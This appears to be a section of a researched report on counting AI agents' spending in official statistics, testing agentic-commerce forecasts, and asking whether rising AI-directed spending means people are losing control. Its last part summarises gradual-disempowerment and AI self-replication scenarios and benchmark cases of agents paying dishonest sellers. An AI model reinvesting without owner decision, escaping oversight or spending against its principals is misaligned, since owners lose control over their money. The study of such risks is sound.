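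The treatment of SPEs also suggests a practical solution: keeping the standard accounts and publishing extra figures beside them. Some users of the statistics wanted compilers to ignore legal arrangements without economic substance. For example, if the shareholders of a domestic factory put a foreign holding company between themselves and the factory, recorded foreign investment rises although nothing at the factory has changed. The Australian staff preferred extra figures because they thought each country would judge substance differently, so one might record a deal that another ignored. The IMF's *G.4 Treatment of Special Purpose Entities and Residency* (2022) reports that a later consultation strongly supported a similar approach, which left the core accounts unchanged and encouraged countries with many SPEs to show them separately.

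National accounts already divide corporations into those controlled by the government, by domestic private owners and from abroad. Statisticians could add a line to each group for companies whose everyday decisions are made by AI software, without moving any company to a different group.

### The nearest fields in other statistics

Other official data come closer to individual decisions than the national accounts do.

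| Statistics | Nearest existing field | Smallest useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Central-bank payment statistics | How the payer authorised the payment | "Of which started by software for the payer" |
| Financial accounts by sector | Assets of investment funds | "Of which rule-managed" and "of which chosen by software with discretion" |
| Business surveys | Whether the business uses AI | Whether software can spend money without approval, and how much it spent |
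| Securities reporting | Who has discretion over investments and votes | A code for decisions that no person reviewed |

The European Central Bank's payment statistics separate payments by how the payer's identity was checked. One category covers card payments that a merchant starts under an earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. A shopping agent acts for the buyer, not the merchant, so most of its purchases would be counted as ordinary online payments. Banks could report agents' purchases on a new line, using the marks that some payment schemes attach to agents' orders. They would also need a "not known" line, since many agents use stores' ordinary web pages, where their orders may not be marked.

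Financial accounts show what each sector owns and owes. The couple's pension savings appear as fund shares held by households, whether the couple picked the funds or the robo-adviser did. Investment funds have their own category, and fund companies could tell statisticians which of their funds follow an index. Advisers would have to report robo-advised accounts separately, and statisticians would have to remove the funds held in those accounts from the total to avoid counting the money twice.

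Business surveys would be the cheapest to change. A useful question for tracking control would be "Last month, did any software spend this business's money without a person approving each payment?" Asking only whether a business uses AI would not show whether its software can spend money. Businesses should also report the amount, since 50 of 1,000 could say yes even if their software spent only $100 each, or $5,000 in total.

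There may be a chance to add such a question. The UN Statistics Division (2025) reports that a task team is developing new indicators of how businesses use AI, automation and robotics, and how these contribute to performance.

European securities reporting already has fields that distinguish investment decisions made by people from those made by algorithms. The nearest US equivalent is Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings. It has columns for investment discretion and voting authority, but "sole" discretion means only that no other manager shares it. A manager whose software picks every share would therefore report the same discretion as one who picks them personally. Adding a code for decisions made by software to both columns would let researchers see software gaining control of votes even if it chose none of the investments.

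A satellite account, a set of tables linked to the national accounts but with its own categories, could bring these figures together without changing GDP. Many countries already use one to measure tourism. One table could list payments that software started, a second the assets it managed at the end of the year, and a third the value added of businesses it ran. The meal-plan agent's $800 would appear in the third, with the owner's sector in one column and the level of delegation in another.

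### Proposals so far

Economists have already called for satellite accounts for AI, but for a different purpose. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats the AI sector as a single economic entity and estimates that its "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in the United States in 2025, growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. These figures measure how much AI the economy produces. Computing that a person buys to summarise emails and computing that an agent buys for itself would both add to production, so statisticians would need a separate measure to show who decided to buy it.

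Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, welcome the new treatment of AI as a distinct asset but want more detailed statistics based on tasks. These would come closer to what is needed, because a survey organised by task could record whether a person or software chooses suppliers, sets prices and approves payments.

US discussion of how to measure AI has focused on jobs and output. Arora (2026), who directs the agency that compiles US GDP, lists three broad aspects of AI that statistical agencies are trying to measure, one of which is its impact on workers, productivity and the economy. The proposals EIG (2026) collected include an economists' letter asking the Department of Labor for better data on AI and jobs, and a plan by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson to avoid underestimating AI's effect on national income.

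*The Agentic Economy* tries to measure a shift towards agents, but it uses AI adoption and investment to represent the capacity of software agents. Investment is a poor measure of delegation, because a company could double its spending on AI and still have a person approve every purchase, or remove the approval step without spending more.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would require AI agents in regulated activities to be registered. It argues that registering agents and data would enlarge the base of identifiable assets on which national accounts depend. A register could help statisticians find assets they had missed and draw survey samples. But the SNA counts software and data whether or not anybody registers them, so registration alone would add nothing to the true value of GDP. Counting registrations could also mislead, because many entries in the blockchain register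 of agents are empty.

### Whether a new category is worth the trouble

Statistical offices have good reason to resist more work. When the UN adopted the new SNA, Britain, the EU and others raised concerns about tight budgets and less comparable figures, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *2025SNAについて* (2025). AI is particularly hard to isolate. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that it is usually included in broader categories such as software and IT services, and that the largest AI companies report it together with their other businesses.

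Asking whether a person made a decision avoids much of the expense of measuring how much of a product's value comes from AI. A bank, for example, can record whether a person approved a payment without that measurement. A statistical office could start with one survey question and add a line to the payment statistics only if the reported amounts were large.

Definitions are a harder problem. In February 2026 the OECD published a paper on what "agentic AI" means and how it differs from individual AI agents (PPC Land, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*). An official statistic called "payments by AI agents" would rise whenever companies relabelled old software as agents. Asking whether a person approved each payment at the time would give a more consistent measure, because the answer doesn't depend on what the software is called. But standing orders go through without that approval, so the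 survey would also need to ask what the software was free to choose.

The most serious objection is that a new category could shift responsibility away from owners. If the accounts had a sector called "AI systems", the couple's $800 would seem to belong to nobody they knew, and a company could cite the official statistics to deny responsibility for its agent. Statistical categories do not determine legal liability, but a separate sector would still suggest that the software was an independent party.

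This argument is much stronger against a new sector than against an "of which" line, which leaves the money with its owner. The $800 would still be recorded under the couple's household, with a note that software managed it. "Owner not identified" would be a more accurate label than "AI system" for the wallet whose owner has vanished, and it would give investigators a reason to keep looking for the engineer.

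## Judging forecasts of agentic commerce

Until statistical offices count what AI agents buy, anyone planning for agentic commerce has to rely on forecasts. The best-known ones for 2030 range from $190 billion to $5 trillion. Much of that gap arises because the forecasts cover different regions and define agentic commerce differently, not because forecasters disagree about how quickly people will let agents shop.

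### What each forecast counts

The largest figures come from the consultancy McKinsey. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025), in *The agentic commerce opportunity*, estimate that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. Both estimates exclude services and business purchasing. "Orchestrate" is used loosely enough to include purchases where a person makes the final decision. In the paper's main example, an agent helps a family move house and buys furniture once they have approved it.

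The paper doesn't say what share of retail these sums represent. It mentions "moderate assumptions" about how ready merchants will be, and its only note on method cites US Census data and forecast adoption rates, even for the worldwide figure. Secondary reports give different shares. One, from the website AI CERTs, puts it at 18% of US consumer spending, which would imply total US consumer spending of $5 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

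Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) is easier to reconstruct. The bank expects agents to account for $190 billion of US e-commerce in 2030, or 10%, with an optimistic case of $385 billion, or 20%. Dividing each amount by its share gives total online sales of about $1.9 trillion. McKinsey's US figure would be about half of that total, so McKinsey must expect agents to handle around half of online shopping, expect a much larger online market, or count purchases in physical stores.

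Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts agentic commerce in 2030 at $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of US e-commerce. Bain counts purchases that agents "initiated, influenced, or completed", but not those where AI only helped with search or discovery. The forecast ends with the stronger claim that AI will complete up to a quarter of transactions.

The smallest forecast, $13.9 billion in 2032 from MarketsandMarkets' *Agentic Commerce Market* (2026), covers the platforms, payment systems and software that agents use, rather than the purchases they make. Those purchases could be much larger. If sellers of this technology earned a 4% fee on each purchase, the rate MarketsandMarkets says OpenAI charged merchants, $13.9 billion in fees would imply $347 billion of purchases.

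| Forecast | Region and year | What it counts | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | US, 2030 | Goods revenue that agents "orchestrate" | $900bn–$1tn | Census data, forecast adoption, moderate assumptions |
| McKinsey | World, 2030 | The same | $3tn–$5tn | The same |
| Morgan Stanley | US, 2030 | Online spending through "agentic shoppers" | $190bn–$385bn | Likely and optimistic shares, with a consumer survey |
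| Bain | US, 2030 | Online sales that agents initiate, influence or complete | $300bn–$500bn | None given |
| MarketsandMarkets | World, 2032 | Revenue from the technology | $13.9bn | 44% annual growth |

Repetition can make one forecast look like several. For example, MarketsandMarkets reports McKinsey's forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion as "industry projections" and changes McKinsey's "could" to "will".

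### A five-step check

Anyone can test a forecast of this kind with a calculator.

1. Fix the definition. Does the forecast count sales that an agent touches, sales that it completes, or revenue from the software?
2. Find today's figure for the same definition and region.
3. Calculate the growth the forecast requires each year.
4. Compare that with how quickly shoppers adopted earlier technologies.
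5. Ask who gains from a high number.

Whether a forecast of agentic commerce comes true can depend entirely on how the term is defined. Bain cites a Salesforce estimate that AI and agents influenced $3 billion of US sales on Black Friday 2025. Gizmodo put US online spending that day at $18 billion, so AI's share was about 17%, already within Bain's range for 2030. Bain's definition excludes search and discovery, so some of the $3 billion wouldn't count, but Bain doesn't estimate how much.

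Morgan Stanley's definition of an AI purchase is also unclear. The bank estimated that 23% of Americans had bought something through AI in the previous month. *Agentic Commerce*, a paper from the investment firm Activant (Watson, Wiesbach and Sarracino, 2026), cites a July 2025 Bain survey which found that only 10% of US consumers had made a purchase with AI tools. Morgan Stanley's respondents may have included people who asked a chatbot for advice and then paid on a store's website.

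The usual baseline for purchases that agents complete is 0.2% of e-commerce by value in 2026. Reaching 10% in 2030 would take a 50-fold rise, with the share multiplying by about 2.7 each year. Reaching 20% would take a 100-fold rise, or about 3.2 times the previous year's share each year. This compares a global baseline with a US forecast, because nobody has published a matching US figure. Black Friday data from payment and fraud-prevention companies suggest a lower baseline of about 0.04%, which would require faster growth.

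| Share in 2026 | Share in 2030 | Growth needed each year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 2.7 times | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.2% | 20% | 3.2 times | 0.6% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.04% | 10% | 4.0 times | 0.16% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.04% | 20% | 4.7 times | 0.19% | 0.9% | 4.2% |

PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* reports a survey in which 38% of merchants expected purchases by agents to exceed 15% of sales within two years. Even the table's fastest path to Morgan Stanley's optimistic case reaches only 2% by then.

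Growth in 2026 was much faster than any of these paths requires. Agents' orders on Forter's network rose 16-fold in 90 days, nearly as much as the first path allows in three years. But growth from a tiny base, just after a popular product has launched, can slow abruptly, as it did in Adobe's figures for visits to US retail sites from AI services. Visits on Black Friday 2025 were up 805% on the year before, or about nine-fold. A year later, 虎嗅网 reports, they were up 100%. A forecast of another nine-fold rise would have overestimated the 2026 visits by a factor of 4.5.

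### How earlier shopping technologies fared

Online shopping spread slowly. Watson and colleagues note that after 25 years it accounts for only about one in six US retail dollars. The pace also varied by product. By 2021, 69% of book, music and video sales were online, compared with only about 5% of food and drink sales. Morgan Stanley expects groceries to be perhaps the biggest source of growth in agentic commerce, so its forecast depends heavily on a category that was slow to move online.

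Mobile shopping is a closer comparison because it also gave people a new way to use existing online stores. The measurement company Comscore estimated that phones and tablets accounted for roughly 2% of US online retail spending in mid-2010, 11% at the end of 2012 and 21% at the end of 2016. If agents' share grew at a constant percentage rate from 0.2%, it would have to rise from 1.4% to 10% in two years to meet Morgan Stanley's likely case. Mobile shopping made a similar jump in about two and a half years. In the optimistic case, agents' share would rise from 2% to 20% in two years, which took mobile shopping about six.

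Voice shopping is the main reason to be cautious about these forecasts. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that Americans' purchases through smart speakers would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022, a 20-fold rise. That is less than half the growth multiple that Morgan Stanley's likely case requires. Millions of people had smart speakers, but The Information reported the same year that only about 2% of people with devices running Amazon's Alexa assistant had bought anything by voice in 2018, and that about 90% of those buyers had not done so again. Official retail statistics don't separate voice purchases, so the exact shortfall is unknown.

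### What happened to Instant Checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout was an early test of the 2025 forecasts. It launched in September 2025 and let US ChatGPT users buy from sellers on Etsy and Shopify without leaving the chat. McKinsey's paper, published the next month, listed the payment protocol behind Instant Checkout among the developments making agentic commerce "an imminent reality".

Few merchants joined ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen merchants on the platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. MarketsandMarkets counts roughly 30 merchants that went live on Instant Checkout in six months, and over a million Shopify merchants in the "onboarding pipeline". A forecast that treated the pipeline as adoption would have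 overstated adoption by a factor of more than 30,000.

OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, by the research company Forrester. Three weeks later, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. In Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), people involved said more bluntly that the programme had not driven sales.

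The episode is good evidence that a launch by a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't guarantee purchases. It is weaker evidence about demand, because shoppers could buy from only a few dozen stores. Some form of checkout through OpenAI's protocol must have survived or returned, because Forter still recorded ChatGPT orders through it in late November.

### Who gains from a high number

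MarketsandMarkets sells market reports, and Activant invests in companies that build tools for agents. McKinsey and Bain sell advice to retailers, who are more likely to buy it if they expect upheaval. One McKinsey partner says in the paper that "this is not a wait-and-see moment". *Agentic Commerce Reality Check* (Media, Ads + Commerce, 2026) collects similar warnings from four consultancies and calls agentic commerce a "collective hallucination". That newsletter has a commercial interest too, because a contrarian view may help it attract more paying subscribers.

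These interests are a reason to look hardest at the assumptions that raise a forecast, though they don't make it wrong. One warning in the newsletter came from the consultancy Kearney, which reported in August 2025 that 60% of consumers expected to use AI agents for shopping within a year. Wahba reports that by November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task. Kearney's figure looks nearly right if asking for advice counts as using an agent, but far too high if the agent has to make the payment.

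### Whether faster AI progress makes the past a poor guide

There are serious reasons to expect agents to spread faster than earlier technologies did. Online shopping could spread only as people got internet access. Schumacher and colleagues point out that about 100 million people, under 2% of the world's population, used the internet in 1999, compared with nearly 5.6 billion, or 68%, in 2025. Agents can also use the websites, cards and delivery services that already exist.

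The software is also improving quickly. McKinsey's paper cites the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on mostly software tasks. Within three months of its launch, Meta's Muse was placing more orders on Forter's network than any other agent, which shows how fast a better product can spread. Unlike Instant Checkout, Muse didn't need merchants to sign up.

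This argument largely rebuts the comparison with early e-commerce, but it is weaker against the comparison with voice shopping, which also relied on existing stores and payment cards. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which should help with trust, but they won't necessarily make people want to delegate. In one survey cited by Watson and colleagues, 89% of consumers who used AI for shopping double-checked its recommendations before buying.

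Even capable agents also can't buy from stores that refuse to deal with them. MarketsandMarkets estimates that Amazon, which blocks many outside agents, controls 40% of US e-commerce. If outside agents remained unable to buy from Amazon, they would need to handle about 17% of all other US online sales to reach 10% of the total, and 33% to reach 20%.

Amazon could also make the forecasts come true by itself. Its shopping assistant, Rufus, can buy products automatically, and Bain's definition includes agents that retailers run. If a quarter of Amazon's sales went through such a feature, agents would account for 10% of US e-commerce even if nobody used one anywhere else. Some of those sales might be repeat orders that used to be called subscriptions.

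### What to look for in 2027

Estimates of agents' share of purchases in 2026 vary widely by source, so switching sources between years could easily look like growth. Each 2027 figure should be compared with a 2026 figure from the same company, measured the same way.

Stripe's data allow one such comparison. Landymore reports that agents placed $20 million in orders over the 2026 Black Friday weekend, which was roughly 0.05% of Stripe's payments. If that share is typical, agents' orders over the 2027 weekend would need to reach about $75 million to be on course for a 10% share in 2030, or $90 million for 20%, assuming Stripe's total doesn't grow.

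The boldest forecast, and the quickest to test, comes from Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, part of the consultancy Accenture. Lichtenberg reports Oteh as saying that agents made less than 1% of US purchases over the 2026 weekend and could make 10% the next year. Manic's figure is one Black Friday order in 6,150, so agents' share would have to rise 615-fold to reach 10%. Forter's count of agents' orders grew 197-fold from the 2025 season, and if agents' share grew that much from Manic's figure, it would reach only about 3%.

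| Forecast | Figure to look for | Would support it | Would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture Song | Agents' share of US purchases, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | Close to 10% | Under 3% |
| Morgan Stanley | Share of online spending, by the measure that gave 0.2% | 0.5% or more | Still about 0.2% |
| McKinsey, if agents must complete the sale | The same | 0.8% or more | Under 0.5% |
| Bain | A large retailer's agent sales, split into influenced and completed | Several percent of sales without search or discovery | Nearly all of it is search or discovery |
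| MarketsandMarkets | Fees and software revenue worldwide | About $2.2 billion | Little change from 2025's $1.1 billion |

The figures needed to judge Bain's forecast may be the hardest to get. State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the field, notes that no major retailer yet separately reports sales that an agent completed from start to finish. Many retailers could not do so. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, from October 2026, found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but that none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently track an AI visit through to a purchase.

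## Does growing AI economic activity signal a loss of human control?

Morgan Stanley expects agents to make 10% of US online purchases in 2030. A chart of agents' spending would not show whether people had lost some control over the economy or had just found an easy way to avoid shopping.

### How control could drain away

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known case for worry. In its scenario, people hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they have little influence left. This doesn't require any AI system to seize power or suddenly become much more capable. The paper's argument about the economy has four steps.

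1. Competition rewards delegation. If one shop's software adjusts prices overnight, a rival who adjusts hers on Monday mornings loses sales until she delegates too.
2. Human labour and judgement matter less. Companies need fewer staff, so workers lose the power that comes from being able to quit or strike.
3. Spending and investment follow AI decisions. Companies make what the software buys and build where the software expects a return.
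4. The pressures that kept the economy serving people weaken. Companies have had to take people's wishes into account because they needed them as workers and customers.

The first three steps are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations by about 15%, but all 15 businesses that Andon Labs gave to AI agents in November 2026 lost money, so delegation is profitable for some tasks but not yet for others. Statisticians can track wages as a share of national income, but nobody measures the share of company decisions that software makes. Agents accounted for only a few hundredths of a percent of spending over the Black Friday weekend, although older software directs far more money in advertising and investment.

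The fourth step is a forecast of how companies and governments would behave if they no longer needed most people. This has never happened, so nobody can test the forecast directly. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the units of text that AI models process, compares this situation to that of oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The incentive is plausible, but the paper overstates its effect when it describes most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Norway also has a lot of oil, but its government shares the proceeds widely.

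*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose total spending in an economy grows from $100 to $1,000, while household spending grows from $70 to $140. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have less reason to care what households want. This is relative disempowerment, and it would become absolute if people could no longer afford what they need, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and electricity.

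### Why delegation may be an ordinary service

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of the first step above, because they expect that a person who has to approve every decision will become a rubber stamp or the company will lose out to a less careful rival. But they see approving every decision as only one extreme form of control. People can also audit a system, monitor it, limit its access, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. If the granola couple cap their shopping agent's budget and check one order in ten, they keep a good deal of control without approving any orders.

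They also expect market forces to limit delegation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and companies arguably neglected safety. Spending by agents could resemble either case. The couple will notice if their agent buys the wrong food processor, but they are much less likely to notice if it overpays by 3% on a thousand small orders, so the market may not punish the supplier.

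In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. People will use an agent when it decides better than they would, but also when it decides slightly worse and saves them a lot of effort. The economists also expect agents to make it worthwhile to do things nobody would otherwise attempt. A person who uses an agent to get dozens of quotes for a small repair, for example, has more choice than before.

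Earlier automation often widened choice in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that technology has greatly increased people's power over their surroundings, and that much factory work now consists of supervising machines. This history is less reassuring if AI can also do the supervising.

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the objection about profits. Even if wages disappeared, income would still go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition may force a company to use AI systems without forcing anyone to let those systems own property. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. The essay concludes that wealth would probably end up with a small number of people, which is a serious problem but a different one from humanity losing control. It gives a rough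 guess that, if AI systems reliably do what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The essay's example of a competitive owner is someone who lets AI systems make as much money as possible "with 0 oversight". This owner has legal title and the profit, but not effective control as defined here. The essay argues that handing decisions to a competent and faithful AI system could get people more of what they want. The disagreement is therefore partly about what control is for. Someone who cares only about outcomes can be content with this arrangement while the system stays faithful, but an owner who never checks has no good way of knowing when it stops being so.

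### Whether people would fight back

Several papers from 2026 discuss whether people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real technologies have provoked political movements, organised resistance and changes of course.

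The response to pricing software supports this criticism. After lawsuits over its rent-setting software, RealPage settled with both renters and the US Justice Department, and New York's legislature voted to ban most surveillance pricing. But in these cases people could see the harm and identify a company responsible. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that resistance has often relied on workers' ability to withhold their labour, which the second step in their account removes.

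*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not meet this standard. A city depends completely on its water company, but its residents can still elect a council that replaces the managers. Spending figures could show that people rely on AI agents, but not that they have lost the ability to change that arrangement.

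*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, describes a way people could lose control that a count of autonomous agents would miss. It predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their results fit human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even though every team includes a person.

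### When the rules decide the outcome

Other researchers think the result depends mainly on how people design markets for agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can tell an agent exactly what they want in every situation, so agents will buy some of the wrong things. In a large market, these mistakes have little effect on prices if they are independent and cancel out.

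Suppose 10,000 households use shopping agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of buying an unwanted bag of figs and a 10% chance of failing to buy a wanted one. The mistakes mostly cancel out, and total sales will typically be within about 45 bags of what the households wanted. If all the agents run on one model that makes only the first mistake, they will buy about 1,000 bags too many. The price of figs will rise and farmers will plant more fig trees because of a quirk of the model.

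Hadfield and Koh also describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and people can't perfectly distinguish them from the others. These machines spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The result is a warning rather than a forecast, because it depends on people being unable to tell the machines apart. Biased agents can also help consumers. In a model by Dai and Koh, which they also cite, agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

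Registration and liability rules could change which of these outcomes occurs. One option is to make a named person or company responsible for everything an agent does. This would probably require new rules because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. The other option is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize, which would mean giving them property of their own.

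In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) focus on how closely agents' markets connect with the human economy. They expect that, by default, a large agent economy will emerge without anyone planning it and will be open enough for a crash among agents to spread to everyone else. A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, but no single company or government controls how open the system is.

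They also worry about agents of unequal ability, since early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. One proposal is to give each user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Even with equal budgets, a better agent could still bid more cleverly. People with weaker agents might lose out in thousands of small negotiations, even if no AI system pursued goals of its own.

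### Whether agents spend as their principals would wish

Experiments can test one part of the disagreement, which is whether agents are good enough to make paying to delegate to them sensible. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, the most detailed test so far, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy information for financial decisions. The models made real x402 payments in 80 tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom tried to cheat them. The models also answered 76 research questions using live data.

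Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) failed only one payment task each and never overpaid or broke a budget. Across all 12 models, 175 of 960 attempts (18%) failed. The most effective trick was to ask for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, which worked in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. Performance therefore depends heavily on the model, and a client could not predict it from the performance of another model from the same company.

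One pair of results shows how hard it is to define good spending. Opus refused to pay a seller another $0.001 for a filing it already had, and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010. It spent $0.022 in total and passed. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001, spent $0.013 in total and failed. Many clients would prefer an agent that refuses to pay cheats, but in this case paying the seller saved money.

Payment records can also fail to reveal poor work. On one research question, two models each spent $0.0075 on the same price data, so a client would have seen no difference in their receipts. GLM 5.3 scored 87 out of 100, but GPT-6 Luna scored zero because its prices failed a required check.

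The benchmark's headline estimate is that models wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, but this includes computing costs and counts an answer that scores 80% as 20% wasted. For Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on this measure, $19.60 of the $21.0 came from imperfect research answers, and almost all of that was the cost of running the model. The study ran each model only once per task, and its authors work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway the models ran through.

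*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested whole markets instead of single buyers. In its simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, agents represent customers and businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search tool worked perfectly. Results got much worse as the market grew.

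Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. A restaurant owner in this market would do better to buy faster software than to hire a better cook. This is a small version of the third step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because businesses would adapt to the buyers' software rather than to the diners. The customers and businesses were artificial, and newer models may have less of this bias. A market designer could also remove much of speed's advantage by making agents wait for several proposals before choosing.

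Real trials so far provide less evidence about independent spending because people stayed closely involved. In the second phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, a person checked every purchase.

### Observations that would tell the two readings apart

Both readings predict that agents will spend more money. They differ on what will happen around the spending.

| What to observe | If people are losing control | If people are buying a service |
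|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Owners overrule software less, even when it makes mistakes | Owners overrule it less where it does well, and more after it fails |
| Withdrawal | Stopping takes longer and costs more each year | People can stop or switch quickly and cheaply, and some do |
| Profits | Software reinvests a growing share without anyone deciding that it should | Owners take the money out or choose to leave it in |
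| Payments between AI-run entities | More of the money circulates among them, and less of it leads to anything people use | Chains of payments may be long, but they end in something a person wanted |
| Judging results | Owners cannot tell good work from bad without trusting similar software | Receipts, audits and independent tests let owners tell |

A falling number of overrides could mean that the software is improving or that reviewers are checking it less carefully, so the number is useful only alongside a test with planted errors. If reviewers keep catching those errors, fewer overrides probably mean better software.

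Many ordinary companies reinvest all their profits because their directors choose to, so the use of profits is weaker evidence for either reading than it might seem. Profits going to a handful of people would support the essay's concern about concentrated wealth, but would not show a general loss of human control.

Payments between AI-run entities can be mistaken for a sign that humans are losing control. Suppose a traveller pays an agent $500 for a holiday, the agent pays a second agent $400 to arrange it, and the second pays a third $300 for the hotel. Only 42% of the $1,200 the agents receive comes from a person, yet everything they do serves the traveller. Public blockchains show a more extreme pattern. Ling and colleagues classed 85% of x402 settlements on Base as fictitious or internal, which reflects operators moving their own money around and is not evidence that machines are building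 an economy for themselves. Statisticians would need to trace each chain of payments to its end and check whether anyone used the result.

The ability to judge results may be the most informative item on the list, because it affects the others. Owners who cannot recognise bad work have no reason to overrule the agent or stop using it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a user who is happy with the price an agent found but cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. Independent tests such as the Agent Money Benchmark can help this user choose an agent, but cannot show whether it did well on a particular purchase.

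### Testing the inference

AI-directed spending can rise without any loss of human control. Suppose the granola couple have always bought $1,500 of oats, nuts and honey a month from one wholesaler, because comparing suppliers would take them a whole day. They start using an agent that collects 40 quotes a month and places the orders. The couple set the quality standard and the highest price, taste a sample from each new supplier, and can go back to the wholesaler with one phone call. AI-directed spending has risen from nothing to $1,500 a month, but the couple have more control than before, because they used to accept whatever the wholesaler charged and couldn't easily tell whether it was fair.

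Human control can also fall while every spending indicator stays the same. Suppose staff at a bank approve $10 million of small business loans a month. In the first year, they read each application carefully and reject 5%. In the second year, the bank gives them an AI model's recommendation and 90 seconds per application. They nearly always follow the model, which also rejects 5%, so the model now largely decides which businesses get a loan. But the same staff still sign the approvals, and the amount lent has not changed. No software makes a payment, so a count of AI-directed money would be zero in both years.

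Advertisers have already lost some control in a way that spending totals don't measure. In January 2025, Meta stopped letting them exclude people by detailed interests, so even an advertiser whose budget stayed the same had less say over who saw its ads. Some of that control may have passed to Meta's staff rather than its software.

These cases show that growth in AI-directed money neither proves a loss of control nor is necessary for one. It could still be weak evidence. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that people are losing control, and then learns that agents' spending has grown tenfold. If such growth were 95% likely when people are losing control and 90% likely when agents are still serving them, the estimate should rise only to 21%.

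Suppose the bank plants ten flawed applications each year, and its staff catch eight in the first year but only two in the second. If a similar decline across many companies had a 60% chance of happening under the loss reading and 15% under the service reading, the same person's estimate should rise from 20% to 50%. These percentages are invented, but almost any plausible ones would still make the decline stronger evidence than increased spending, because both sides already expect agents to spend more.
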